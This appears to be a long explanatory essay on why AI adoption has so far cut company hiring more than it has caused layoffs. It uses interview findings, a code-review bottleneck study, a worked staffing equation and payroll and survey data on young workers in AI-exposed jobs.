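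The software seems to have been good enough, since some reviewers needed only two minutes per document. If ten minutes was normal before, a reviewer got through six documents an hour, while someone who needs two minutes could get through 30. Average output would have doubled if only a quarter of the reviewers had kept that pace all day and the rest had worked as before.

Managers were still struggling to persuade staff to take on twice the workload, so the quick reviewers were probably finishing their usual number of documents early. They may also have been given easier documents, or approved the AI's suggestions without reading them properly. If so, the two-minute figure overstates what the tool can safely do.

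The company had changed the tool but not what reviewers gained from using it. Management wanted them to do twice the work, and if they succeeded, they would show that the company needed few new reviewers. Managers were considering gift cards, but these would have given reviewers only a small part of the money they saved the company. By the time of the interview, some reviewers were working much faster, but the hiring cut was still a target, and Huxiu mentions no reviewer losing a job.

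Companies depend even more on the goodwill of experts. The expert who compared helping with automation to building their own coffin could resist by cooperating half-heartedly. A claims specialist writing instructions for an AI system, for example, might leave out the unusual cases that take years to learn. The manager would struggle to notice, because the specialist is also the person best able to judge the system's output.

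Some managers respond by watching employees more closely. One supervisor began each day with an AI-generated report on employees' workloads and error rates, and could immediately ask why somebody had slowed down in a particular hour. An engineering executive said that employees now had to make their work clear to the boss's AI agent as well as to the boss. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, reported Anthropic's finding that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched.

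Hourly figures might show which document reviewers were finishing early. But judging reviewers by those figures could penalise careful work, because a reviewer who spends ten minutes finding a serious error looks slower than one who approves the same document in two. Experts who already fear for their jobs are also unlikely to become more helpful if they are watched more closely.

### Employees' own experiments

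Employees who find their own uses for AI often keep the benefits to themselves. At one law firm, two partners called in a legal assistant, Mark, to talk about AI. Mark expected to lose the job, but the partners had noticed that the letters Mark drafted with AI were better than other people's and wanted to know how Mark wrote the prompts. Mark considered the method a trade secret and did not want to share it.

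Mark wanted to keep an advantage over colleagues, and the employees who preferred to walk the dog wanted to keep ten free hours a week, far more than most workers save. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. Only 9% said it saved them eight or more hours a week, but that group accounted for more than half of the hours saved. Time savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority.

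In a typical office of 100 people, those nine would save at least 72 hours a week in total, the equivalent of nearly two full-time jobs. But the nine may do quite different things, and their manager may not know who they are. The hours are also workers' own estimates, which could be too high. Anthropic noted in its 2025 survey that METR, a non-profit that studies AI, had found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up on code they knew well.

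Someone has to maintain the software that employees make for themselves. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard with AI, but commercial products cost only $30 to $100 a month, so building its own would save the firm at most $1,200 a year. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, one hour of repairs a month would use up the whole saving.

The director did the calculation and dropped the idea. An employee who builds a tool in an afternoon may never do that calculation, and may change jobs after colleagues have come to rely on the tool. The chemical plant's filtration program is more worrying than a recruitment dashboard because an error in it could affect what the plant produces.

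AI-written messages also shift work from the sender to the recipients. One heavy user sent the IT team seven pages of instructions, and others used Claude to email the whole company. One colleague replied in a group chat that they weren't going to read these AI emails. Huxiu notes that the sender may spend a few seconds on a message that takes each recipient more than ten minutes to understand. If 30 people read it, they spend at least five hours on it in total, but the sender may still truthfully report that AI has made email faster.

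Some AI-written work is easy to read but wrong. A chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions. Only someone who knows which assumptions have changed can catch that error, and a junior employee with the same AI tool might have passed the forecast on.

### Merged roles and new duties

The uses of AI that interviewees most valued often came with changes to jobs or departments. Some companies combined product management, design, programming and testing in one role, so one employee could take a product from idea to release. Others made one salesperson responsible for finding customers, selling to large accounts and looking after clients once they had bought. The companies did this by widening existing jobs or creating new ones.

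Merging roles can save more time than speeding up any one of them. If AI cuts the programming for a small feature from a week to an hour, a three-day wait for a designer becomes most of the delay. An employee who can do both jobs with AI avoids the wait. An engineer in Anthropic's 2025 survey said that building something, arranging meetings and revising it used to take a couple of weeks but could now be done in a working session of a couple of hours.

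There are also drawbacks. A separate tester is more likely to notice what the programmer overlooked. Some engineers at Anthropic also worried that working across so many fields was weakening the deeper skills they needed to check Claude's code.

A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, gives some outside support for the importance of merged roles. It reports that in jobs where AI can automate many tasks, human resources executives see the effects of AI more in combined roles and avoided hiring. This is still executives' opinion, but Anthropic did not choose the executives. The two effects may well go together, because a company that combines four roles into one may need fewer people and can cut staff by not replacing those who leave.

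Other companies moved employees "toward the tasks that AI can’t yet accomplish", in a phrase Cawley quotes from the report. Project managers at a construction company used to phone every building site each morning, collect progress reports and compile them for clients. An AI agent now does this, and the managers spend that time talking to clients about the more important problems. At a law firm, junior lawyers now revise AI drafts alongside senior ones instead of writing first drafts alone.

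Faisal lists code review, sales judgement and strategic decisions among the tasks that companies moved staff to. These tasks have become more urgent because programming is so much faster. A team that can build ten features in the time it once took to build one has to decide which ones customers want. The chief technology officer who called Claude a terrible product manager thought this decision depended largely on human taste.

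However, the set of tasks AI does poorly is shrinking. In 2025 Anthropic's engineers said they usually kept high-level design for themselves, but that the division between their work and AI's kept changing. Over the preceding six months, design and planning had risen from 1% to 10% of their use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A company that builds a new job around what AI can't do may therefore have to redesign that job soon.

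Anthropic's evidence that companies benefit from reorganising comes largely from a chart that plots use cases by the value interviewees reported and by how much the organisation had changed. Higher-value uses tended to involve more change. The document-review company fits this pattern because it introduced a capable tool but left the reviewers' jobs much the same. So does the account of the hotel-services director, who said employees gained little because they had no authority to change how the work was done.

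But the chart can't establish that reorganising makes AI more valuable. A company is more likely to reorganise a department around a tool that already works well, so the value may have come before the change. The same person also usually judged both the extent of the reorganisation and the value of the AI, and a manager who has spent six months merging teams will be reluctant to say it didn't help. A better test would compare similar departments that received the same tool, with only some of them reorganising. The claim is plausible and the individual cases support it, but without such a test the size of the benefit is unknown.

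### Human review as a bottleneck

The obstacle interviewees complained about most often was having too much AI output to review. If people must check what AI produces, faster production eventually stops helping because unchecked work piles up. This would explain why companies with very capable AI still need experienced staff.

Anthropic has found the same problem in its own offices. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reported that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at the company came from agents waiting for a person to respond. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The 80% is a share of delays, not of working time, so if agents stood idle for a tenth of a session, waiting for people would account for only 8% of the session.

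Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's employees had responded by building tools to track their agents and monitoring what the agents do, which the economists call "meta-work". Hiring managers had begun to emphasise autonomy and judgement more, relative to technical expertise. But the same economists wrote *Working with AI*, so their study of Anthropic is not an independent test of the explanation.

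In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) studied software development using records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The August 2026 version of the paper covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records follow code from when an engineer writes it until the firm puts it into use, so they can show where work is delayed.

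Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted an AI tool with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted it. Suppose engineers at one firm write 40% more code after adopting agents, while engineers at a similar firm still waiting for legal approval write 10% more. The 30-percentage-point difference is the estimated effect of the agents. This method works only if code output at the two firms would have grown equally without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that how long a firm takes over security checks and legal approval has little to do with how fast it is growing. This is reasonable, though a firm expecting rapid growth might speed up the approval.

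They studied AI assistants, which suggest code while an engineer works, separately from agents.

| Measure of code written | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (code submitted for review) | +5% | +23% |

All three effects of agents were statistically significant. For assistants, only the effect on commits was.

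However, firms did not finish much more software. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and projects that teams completed in Jira, a program for managing engineering work. They found small increases that could have been due to chance, and they could rule out a rise of more than 12% from using agents. They also predicted how long each task would take an engineer and found no sign that tasks had become larger.

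The extra code appears to have been held up in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and engineers had to revise a larger share of the code. The larger amount of code and its lower quality could both contribute to this.

Longer reviews can cancel most of the time saved by writing code faster. Suppose a feature takes ten hours to write and five to review. If engineers use AI to write 30% faster, writing takes 7.7 hours, the total falls from 15 hours to 12.7, and the team can finish 18% more features. But if reviewing the AI code takes seven hours instead of five, the total is 14.7 hours and the team can finish only 2% more.

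Chen and Stratton's results are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's interviews. They found no significant effect of agents on the total number of people working at a firm and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%, or 29 jobs at a company of 1,000 people. Many companies could still have hired a little less, but large reductions across most firms would probably have shown up in the results. The estimate for engineers alone is much less precise. It rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a firm with 100 engineers could have lost 13 of those jobs to AI without contradicting the result.

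The paper, which Anthropic had no part in producing, strongly supports the review explanation in software. It is weaker evidence about law firms or construction companies, where people check AI's work in other ways. It may also miss some benefits. If a chemical plant's quality-control staff write their own monitoring program, the program probably won't appear in an engineering department's list of completed tasks.

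The August version's data also end in March 2026, and AI has improved quickly since. Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November with data up to August 2026, covering 445 million events and 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, read the new version as evidence that AI now produces code faster than developers can read it.

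Better AI can increase the need for human checking before reducing it. In August 2025, more than half of the Anthropic engineers surveyed said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, largely because they had to check the results. A year later, the company's AI agents were far more capable and did far more work, and human attention had become the main constraint.

AI may eventually do the checking as well. The site that published Faisal's article also reported that Anthropic had launched Claude Ship, in which AI agents review, fix and approve code changes. If such agents catch errors as reliably as experienced engineers, firms could finish much more software than Chen and Stratton measured, and would have one fewer reason to keep as many engineers.

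## Why would AI reduce hiring before it causes layoffs?

AI is likely to reduce hiring first because a company can shrink by not replacing people who leave. That is not enough only when AI reduces the number of workers the company needs faster than workers leave.

### The staffing equation

Over a year, a company's headcount follows a simple rule:

next year's staff = this year's staff + hires − departures − layoffs

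Take a company with 1,000 employees, 12% of whom resign or retire each year. It expects demand for its product to grow by 8%, so without AI it would need 1,080 people. Since 120 leave and 880 remain, it would have to hire 200.

If AI raises output per worker by 10%, the company needs only about 982 people (1,080 ÷ 1.10). It hires 102 people instead of 200, which cuts hiring roughly in half without any layoffs.

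The company makes 98 fewer hires than it would have without AI. It hires 102 people to replace the 120 who leave, which leaves 18 vacancies empty, and it doesn't create 80 new posts it would otherwise have needed to keep up with demand. Anthropic's interviewees described both kinds of reduction, and most of theirs also came from not adding posts as their companies grew.

Headcount falls in this example because output per worker grows faster than demand. If productivity rose by only 5%, the company would need 1,029 people and hire 149, so it would still grow while hiring less. Many companies in the study grew without their usual recruitment, and AI had probably raised their output per worker by no more than demand had grown.

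### When layoffs begin

Let N be the number of staff, d the growth in demand, q the share of staff who leave and g the growth in output per worker. The company needs N(1 + d)/(1 + g) people and has N(1 − q) left after departures. It has too many when the first number is smaller than the second, which happens when

g > (1 + d)/(1 − q) − 1.

In the example, the threshold is 1.08/0.88 − 1, or about 23%. If AI doubled the original 10% gain to 20%, the company would still hire 20 people and lay off none.

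Gains of that size may still be unusual for whole companies. In software, Chen and Stratton estimated that using agents increased completed tasks by at most 12%. Fast-growing firms can absorb even larger gains without layoffs. If demand rises by 50% a year and 12% of staff leave, productivity would have to rise by more than 70% before the firm needed to cut jobs. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, yet the company was still recruiting.

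Weaker demand and fewer resignations both lower the threshold. The table shows the effect of the same 10% productivity gain under different conditions at a company that starts with 1,000 staff.

| Conditions | Staff needed | Staff left after departures | Hires | Layoffs | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand up 8%, 12% leave | 982 | 880 | 102 | 0 | 23% |
| Demand up 8%, 6% leave | 982 | 940 | 42 | 0 | 15% |
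| Demand down 5%, 12% leave | 864 | 880 | 0 | 16 | 8% |
| Demand down 5%, 6% leave | 864 | 940 | 0 | 76 | 1% |

When demand falls by 5%, the same AI gain leads to 16 layoffs. Neither AI nor the fall in demand would have caused them alone, so a manager could truthfully blame either one. Without AI, the company would need 950 people after the fall in demand and would still hire 70.

When fewer people resign, AI prevents the same number of hires, but that number is a larger share of the hires the company would otherwise have made. With 6% leaving, the company hires 42 people instead of 140, a fall of 70% rather than 49%. A large drop in hiring therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large gain from AI.

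Resignations also depend on how much other employers are hiring, because many people resign when they have found another job. One company can comfortably shrink through attrition while others keep hiring, but if thousands try it at once, fewer employees will leave each one. Retirements would continue, but they may not reduce headcount much at a company with a young workforce.

A company below the threshold can also have too many workers in one department. If AI raises output per worker by 50% in a customer-service department of 100 people, and demand grows by the same 8%, the department needs 72 people but has 88 left after departures. The company must find other work for 16 people or lay them off, even if it is hiring engineers. Small teams can't rely on attrition, because if each member of a team of ten has a 12% chance of leaving in a given year, there is a 28% chance that nobody leaves.

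When AI takes over an entire job, the company no longer needs anyone to do it, no matter how fast sales are growing. This may have happened at the two companies in the study that laid people off.

More often, AI takes over part of many people's work, which makes layoffs awkward. If each member of an eleven-person team becomes 10% more productive, ten people can do the work of eleven, but none of the eleven is idle. To lay one off, a manager would have to choose someone and divide up their tasks. When someone resigns, the manager has to divide up the tasks anyway and may find that the team doesn't need a replacement.

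In its study of observed exposure, Anthropic cites the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who analyse an "O-ring" model of jobs. In this model, the value of each task depends on how well the worker does the others, and employment may not change until AI has reached every task in the job to some degree.

### What it costs to change the workforce

The equation shows that a company can often avoid layoffs, but it doesn't explain why the company would want to. The company in the first example could lay off 50 long-serving employees and hire 152 people instead of 102. Economists say companies rarely do this because of adjustment costs, which are the costs of changing a workforce, apart from wages. These costs include severance pay, recruitment, training and the output a company loses while people learn new duties.

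Hamermesh (1988), in *Labor Demand and the Structure of Adjustment Costs*, used monthly data from individual plants to study how employment responds to changes in demand. Plants kept the same number of workers after small changes and moved immediately to a new level after large ones. Total employment across many plants looks smoother because they adjust at different times. Hamermesh studied demand, not new technology, but a company with slightly too many staff because of AI has the same reason to wait before cutting jobs.

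Suppose each layoff costs two months' pay in severance, including any notice period the law requires. In the example with 16 surplus employees, about nine of the remaining 880 leave each month, so attrition would remove the surplus in less than two months. Waiting is cheaper, so the company would probably lay off nobody.

If only 6% of employees leave each year, fewer than five leave each month, and departures would take about 16 months to eliminate a surplus of 76. The company would do better to keep about nine of the surplus employees and lay off the other 67. This calculation assumes that demand stays flat afterwards and that surplus employees produce nothing useful. If they can do other work, the company has more reason to wait for people to leave.

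Severance alone doesn't move the threshold far. In the original example, two months' pay would raise it from about 23% to 25%.

Economists also distinguish between gross and net adjustment costs. Gross costs, such as a recruiter's fee, arise each time someone joins or leaves. Net costs arise when the total number of employees changes, for instance because a smaller team has to reorganise its shifts. Cutting 20 posts brings the same net cost whether the 20 people resign or the company dismisses them, so only gross costs give the company a reason to prefer attrition.

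Both kinds seem to matter. *Turnover and the Dynamics of Labor Demand* found that each influenced employment decisions in US manufacturing, using turnover records available only up to 1981. *Labor Demand and the Source of Adjustment Costs* tried to separate them using records from a hospital and three small manufacturing plants. This evidence is old and comes from workplaces very unlike a law firm that uses Claude. It supports the general mechanism, but we can't use it to estimate how much a layoff costs such a firm today.

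Uncertainty about AI can reduce hiring even before AI has saved any work. For example, an employee might bring in $10,000 a year more than they cost, while recruiting and training a new one costs $15,000 and severance costs $10,000. A new employee who stays for three years earns the company $15,000 after recruiting and training costs. If AI makes the job unnecessary after one year, the company loses $15,000, including severance. If managers think that is more likely than not, they have a financial reason not to hire.

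A company should still keep an existing employee in the same job, because it has already paid for the training, the employee brings in $10,000 this year, and severance will cost no more later than it does now. The same forecast about AI can therefore lead a company to stop hiring without laying anyone off.

Bentolila and Bertola (1990) modelled a similar problem in *Firing Costs and Labour Demand*. In their model, firing costs discourage firing more than they discourage hiring, and slightly increase average employment in the long run. They argued that high firing costs, slower and less certain growth, and lower attrition helped explain employment in the largest European countries after the first oil shock of the 1970s. American employers generally face lower firing costs than European ones, so these costs probably have less effect at the companies Anthropic studied.

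### Which reasons the interviews support

The best-supported reason for avoiding layoffs in the interviews is that companies need their experts' help to make AI work, and some experts already resist. A company that dismissed half its claims specialists after its first successful AI project could expect little help from the rest with the second.

Experts are valuable during an AI rollout because they know things the company has never written down, and the company loses that knowledge if they leave. But it loses knowledge through attrition too, and it doesn't choose who resigns. The best employees often have the most offers elsewhere. A company worried only about expertise might therefore prefer a few carefully chosen layoffs to a year of unplanned resignations.

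The interviews show that employees are anxious, but they don't show that managers avoid layoffs to protect morale. Huxiu describes an operations manager who woke at three in the morning, worried about the future, and asked Claude how to stand out enough that AI couldn't take over the whole job. Faisal reports that automation imposed from above could make people feel insecure. These fears arose at companies that mostly hadn't laid anyone off, so a hiring freeze doesn't remove them, though layoffs would probably make them worse.

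Severance and legal notice remain a theoretical explanation for these companies, since none of the interviewees quoted by Huxiu, Faisal or Neely mentions either. Clients can usually end a contract without paying severance, so if dismissal costs protect employees, companies should cut contractors more readily. Nine companies cut contractors and two made layoffs, which indirectly supports this explanation, but the numbers are small and contractors' work may also be easier to automate.

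Uncertainty may be one reason the health-management company bought tokens instead of recruiting. If sales disappoint, a company can usually buy fewer tokens the next month, but it can't undo a hire as easily. This is an inference, because the company's head of engineering talked about the extra capacity and didn't mention flexibility.

### What happened to routine jobs in recessions

Research on earlier automation gives a strong reason to doubt that companies will keep adjusting so gently. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Jaimovich and Siu (2020) studied routine occupations, which consist largely of predictable tasks and mostly pay mid-range wages. The share of Americans in these jobs had been shrinking for 35 years, and essentially all the losses came during economic downturns.

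The jobs did not come back afterwards. This slowed the recovery in total employment, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research (2013) summary of an earlier version of the paper. Jaimovich and Siu found that routine occupations could account for the "jobless recoveries" after recent recessions, in which output recovered long before employment did.

The staffing equation can produce the same pattern. In the example, a 5% fall in demand lowers the productivity gain above which the company makes layoffs from 23% to 8%, so a gain that had only slowed recruitment now causes layoffs. If resignations also fall, as they tend to when jobs are scarce, the company lays off 76 people instead of 16. When demand returns to its original level, the company needs only 909 people to produce what 1,000 used to.

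Companies may also have more spare labour than they realise. Some employees in the study hid the time AI saved them. Suppose AI could raise output per worker by 20%, but staff keep half the gain as free time. While sales are growing, managers see a 10% gain and hire 102 people. If a recession makes managers look harder and they find the rest of the gain, the company needs only 792 people and has 88 too many.

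Other research suggests that recessions did not always work this way. *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* used quarterly data on US occupations from 1976 to 2013 and found a change around 1990 in how routine and non-routine jobs moved with the economy. Without that change, employment would have recovered significantly more strongly from the three recessions that followed, though three is a small number from which to predict the next one.

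It is also unclear how much of the earlier loss machines caused. In *Job Polarization Leaves Middle-Skilled Workers Out in the Cold*, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributes the decline in routine work to automation, combined in some cases with moving jobs abroad. AI also affects different workers than earlier automation did. Anthropic found that the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more on average than those with no observed exposure. Companies may try harder to keep highly trained staff through a recession, or they may be more willing to lay them off because each layoff saves more money.

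Even so, the research gives good reason not to assume the current lack of layoffs will last. Interviews from a few months of 2026 can't show how the same companies would behave in a recession. In November, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI boom hits its ‘final stages’ as Anthropic goes public* that US hiring was stuck near 50,000 jobs a month and that JPMorgan expected growth to slow.

### Faster progress in AI

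Layoffs could also begin without a recession if AI improves quickly enough. The threshold applies to each year separately, so a company can absorb a very large productivity gain if it is spread over several years. With demand growing by 8% a year and 12% of staff leaving each year, three annual productivity gains of 10%, which together raise output per worker by 33%, would reduce headcount from 1,000 to 946 without any layoffs. If the whole 33% came in one year, the company would need 811 people but still have 880 after departures, or 69 too many.

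Gains from AI may well come in jumps. A company can spend two years buying tools that change little and then reorganise a department in a month. A new model may also be able to do the last few tasks that kept people in a job.

The payments company Block may have crossed the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that Block cut nearly half its workforce in February, citing AI as a reason. To produce the same amount with half the staff, a company must double its output per worker, which is far more than the gains Chen and Stratton measured. Block may have achieved that, may have expected to achieve it later, or may have had too many employees to begin with.

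*Scenarios for our Economic Future*, by Anthropic's economics team, models the US economy to 2030 at different rates of AI-driven growth. Unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of economic growth. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only in scenarios where growth is faster than any in history. These results depend on assumptions about what AI will be able to do and how widely companies will use it. They also describe the whole economy, where people laid off by one company can find work at another, so they don't rule out layoffs at individual firms under slower growth.

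### Lower prices and more customers

AI can also affect demand, which the examples so far have treated as separate. If AI makes a product cheaper to produce, the company can lower its price and sell more, and it may then need more people. Amodei made a similar argument when he cited the Jevons paradox.

When output per worker rises 10%, the labour cost of each unit falls by about 9%. If the company passes this saving on to customers and sells an extra 5% as a result, it needs 1,031 people and hires 151. If it sells an extra 10%, it needs 1,080 and hires 200, the same number as without AI. If it sells an extra 21%, it hires 308. AI therefore increases the company's hiring when it raises sales by a larger percentage than it raises output per worker.

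Many businesses would find that condition hard to meet. If wages make up half of a company's costs, a 9% fall in labour costs allows a price cut of only about 4.5%, before counting the cost of the AI. A law firm's clients won't start twice as many lawsuits just because each is slightly cheaper. Software seems more promising, because many companies have a long list of programs they want but can't afford.

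Better products could also attract customers without a price cut. The interviews include many examples of companies using AI to improve what they sell, but much less evidence that the extra business led to hiring, since the companies that hired more did so mainly to roll out AI tools.

It may be too early to see cheaper products lead to more hiring. A manager can cancel a job advertisement in an afternoon, but a company that launches a cheaper product may wait a year or more for enough new customers to justify hiring. Hiring could therefore fall first and recover later, provided the customers arrive before AI can do the extra work too.

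## Do payroll records and national surveys show the same pattern?

Payroll records and national surveys support part of what Anthropic's interviewees described. American employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for occupations exposed to AI, but economists have found no widespread job losses in those occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations have kept pace with everyone else, and it is still unclear how much of the decline in hiring young workers was caused by AI.

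### Young workers in ADP's payroll records

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together have more than 26 million American employees. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had a combined 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

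The three Stanford economists sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, mainly using Eloundou and colleagues' scores for individual tasks. According to Anthropic, a task scores 1 if a large language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if it would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. The scores measure what AI could do, so an occupation can count as exposed even if few people in it use AI.

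Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end. There would have been 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest, so the shortfall is 21 out of 110, or 19%. About half of this shortfall reflects growth in the less exposed occupations, so 19% is not the share of young people's exposed jobs that disappeared.

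By the newer measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. These figures aren't comparable with the 13% in the August 2025 version of the study or the 16% in a later one. Those two estimates compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, to remove the effect of anything that hit the whole firm, such as a bad year for sales. The newer measure doesn't make this adjustment.

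The within-firm estimates still point to a decline, but they now depend more on technical choices. The economists acknowledge this in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary for general readers, and accept that it raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. The original 13% estimate is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed.

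In a more formal test, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018. Growth in young people's employment was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 25 points. The difference was 0.1 points among workers aged 35 to 40 and 0.9 points among those over 50, and chance could easily produce either of these.

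The economists also measured hiring and departures separately, so their study is especially relevant to Anthropic's claim. They found that the employment gap opened because hiring rates diverged. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and departures have fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

This is better evidence for reduced hiring than for a lack of layoffs, because departures include resignations. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young workers resign in a year and their employers lay off 40. If 220 resign the next year and employers lay off 60, total departures fall from 340 to 280 even though layoffs rise by half. Fewer departures are therefore consistent with some additional layoffs, though not with a mass exodus from exposed jobs.

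How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI (automation) from those where they mostly work alongside it. A one-standard-deviation increase in the automation measure was associated with a fall of about 10% in young people's employment. Working alongside AI had no significant relationship with young people's employment and a small positive relationship with employment among workers over 40.

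One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners' work. A general slump in office jobs explains it less well, because a slump should also have affected occupations where people use AI as an assistant. But the occupations differ in other ways too, and the people who talk to Claude about a job may not be typical of the people who do that job.

### Government data on the same workers

ADP's clients aren't a random sample of American employers. The firms in the study are larger than average, and their employees work in more exposed occupations. The main results follow a fixed set of firms, so they leave out firms that closed and firms that opened after 2021, such as a start-up that hires graduates whom an established firm turned away. However, the economists found a similar pattern when they let firms enter and leave the sample.

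They checked their results against the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. The table compares growth in young people's employment between 2022 and 2024 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. A negative number means growth was lower in the most exposed occupations.

| Sector | Gap in ADP records, percentage points | Gap in Census survey, percentage points | 95% interval for the survey |
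|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −2.2 | −5.5 to +1.1 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | +10.4 to +38.6 |

For the country as a whole, the survey's gap is about a sixth of ADP's and could be zero. But the two gaps are close in professional, information and financial services, which include law firms, software companies and hedge funds like those in Anthropic's study. They differ mainly in schools, hospitals and government offices, where the survey shows young people doing much better in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones.

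Part of the discrepancy may come from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration, which altered the number of people each survey respondent represents in 2024. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted each respondent equally, the national gap rose from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's. Young people seem to have lost ground in exposed office jobs, but the 19% figure probably exaggerates the loss across the economy.

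The Census Bureau also has administrative records that link employers to their employees. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used them to compare industries within each state by AI exposure. In the most exposed fifth of these state-industry combinations, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12%, after statistical adjustments, in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. Tucker measured hires directly and found that a fall in hiring was the main cause.

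Government records therefore support the claim about hiring without relying on data from ADP's clients. Tucker's measure of exposure to AI is less precise, though, because it compares industries rather than occupations, so an accountant and a cleaner at the same bank count as equally exposed.

AI also doesn't easily explain the timing. According to *You're (not) Hired*, the fall in hires was immediate and lasting. Few companies could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within months of its release, so an immediate fall suggests that employers were anticipating AI's effects or that something else had already reduced hiring. AI may have contributed more later, as its abilities improved and more companies used it.

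SIEPR reports that studies in both the US and the UK found that hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs began to fall in 2022.

### Unemployment and job starts in household surveys

In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory published a study for Anthropic that used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They sorted workers by observed exposure, their measure based on how people use Claude.

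Observed exposure counts a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and Claude's usage records show enough work-related use for that task. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works with Claude gets half. Suppose an office worker spends 50% of the week on tasks that Claude's customers have fully automated, 30% on tasks that customers do with Claude's help, and 20% on tasks that customers don't use Claude for. The job's observed exposure is 50% plus half of 30%, or 65%.

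Computer programmers are the most exposed by this measure, at 75%, and data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, have no observed exposure. Actual use is far below what is theoretically possible. In computing and mathematical occupations, Claude covered 33% of tasks, while 94% is theoretically possible.

The measure has some predictive value. For every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of an occupation's growth from 2024 to 2034 was 0.6 points lower. Eloundou and colleagues' scores alone had no such relationship with the forecasts. But observed exposure reflects who uses Claude as well as what AI can do, so it may understate exposure in occupations where people prefer another company's product.

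Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among workers with no exposure, before and after ChatGPT's release. The gap widened slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

The study could still have missed a fairly serious effect. The researchers estimated that they could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed group was around 3%, so the number of unemployed people in that group could have risen by almost a third without producing a clear result. The study rules out a white-collar recession on the scale of 2007–2009, when national unemployment doubled, but not a modest increase in layoffs.

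Because unemployment figures by occupation leave out people looking for their first job, Massenkoff and McCrory also measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started a new job from one month to the next. About 2% a month started jobs in unexposed occupations, and this rate stayed steady. From 2024, the rate for highly exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, or about five fewer starts a month per 1,000 young people.

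Job starts in exposed occupations averaged 14% below their 2022 rate over the period since ChatGPT's release. Anthropic describes this as barely statistically significant. If that refers to the usual 95% standard, the true fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 28%. There was no similar fall among workers over 25.

TechInformed reports that on 8 March Anthropic corrected the chart of these job starts because the labels for the exposed and unexposed groups were swapped. The original chart therefore appeared to show hiring weakening in jobs AI barely touches. The corrected version shows the decline in the exposed occupations, in line with the ADP results.

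This part of the study tracks people starting jobs, but not why others left theirs. Fewer starts can also mean that young people are staying with their current employer, going back to university or taking a different kind of job. Respondents sometimes describe the same job differently from month to month, which makes the survey's count of job changes less reliable. The result agrees with ADP's records but supports them only modestly.

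### Studies that found little or no effect

Several studies of the whole workforce have found no clear effect of AI on employment. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the mix of occupations in the Current Population Survey, reasoning that a major disruption from AI would change how many people work in each. Anthropic describes the changes the lab found as unremarkable. A research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) also lists Yale's 2026 update among the studies that found no aggregate effect.

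Yale's method can't show whether employers are hiring less or losing more staff. It would also miss a shift from young to experienced workers within an occupation. If a software company employs ten fewer junior programmers and ten more senior ones, it has as many programmers as before.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, compared unemployment among workers more and less exposed to AI, using five measures of exposure. According to Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again*, three measures showed no detectable difference, and the other two showed a difference of only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. These results provide evidence against mass layoffs but little evidence about the hiring of graduates.

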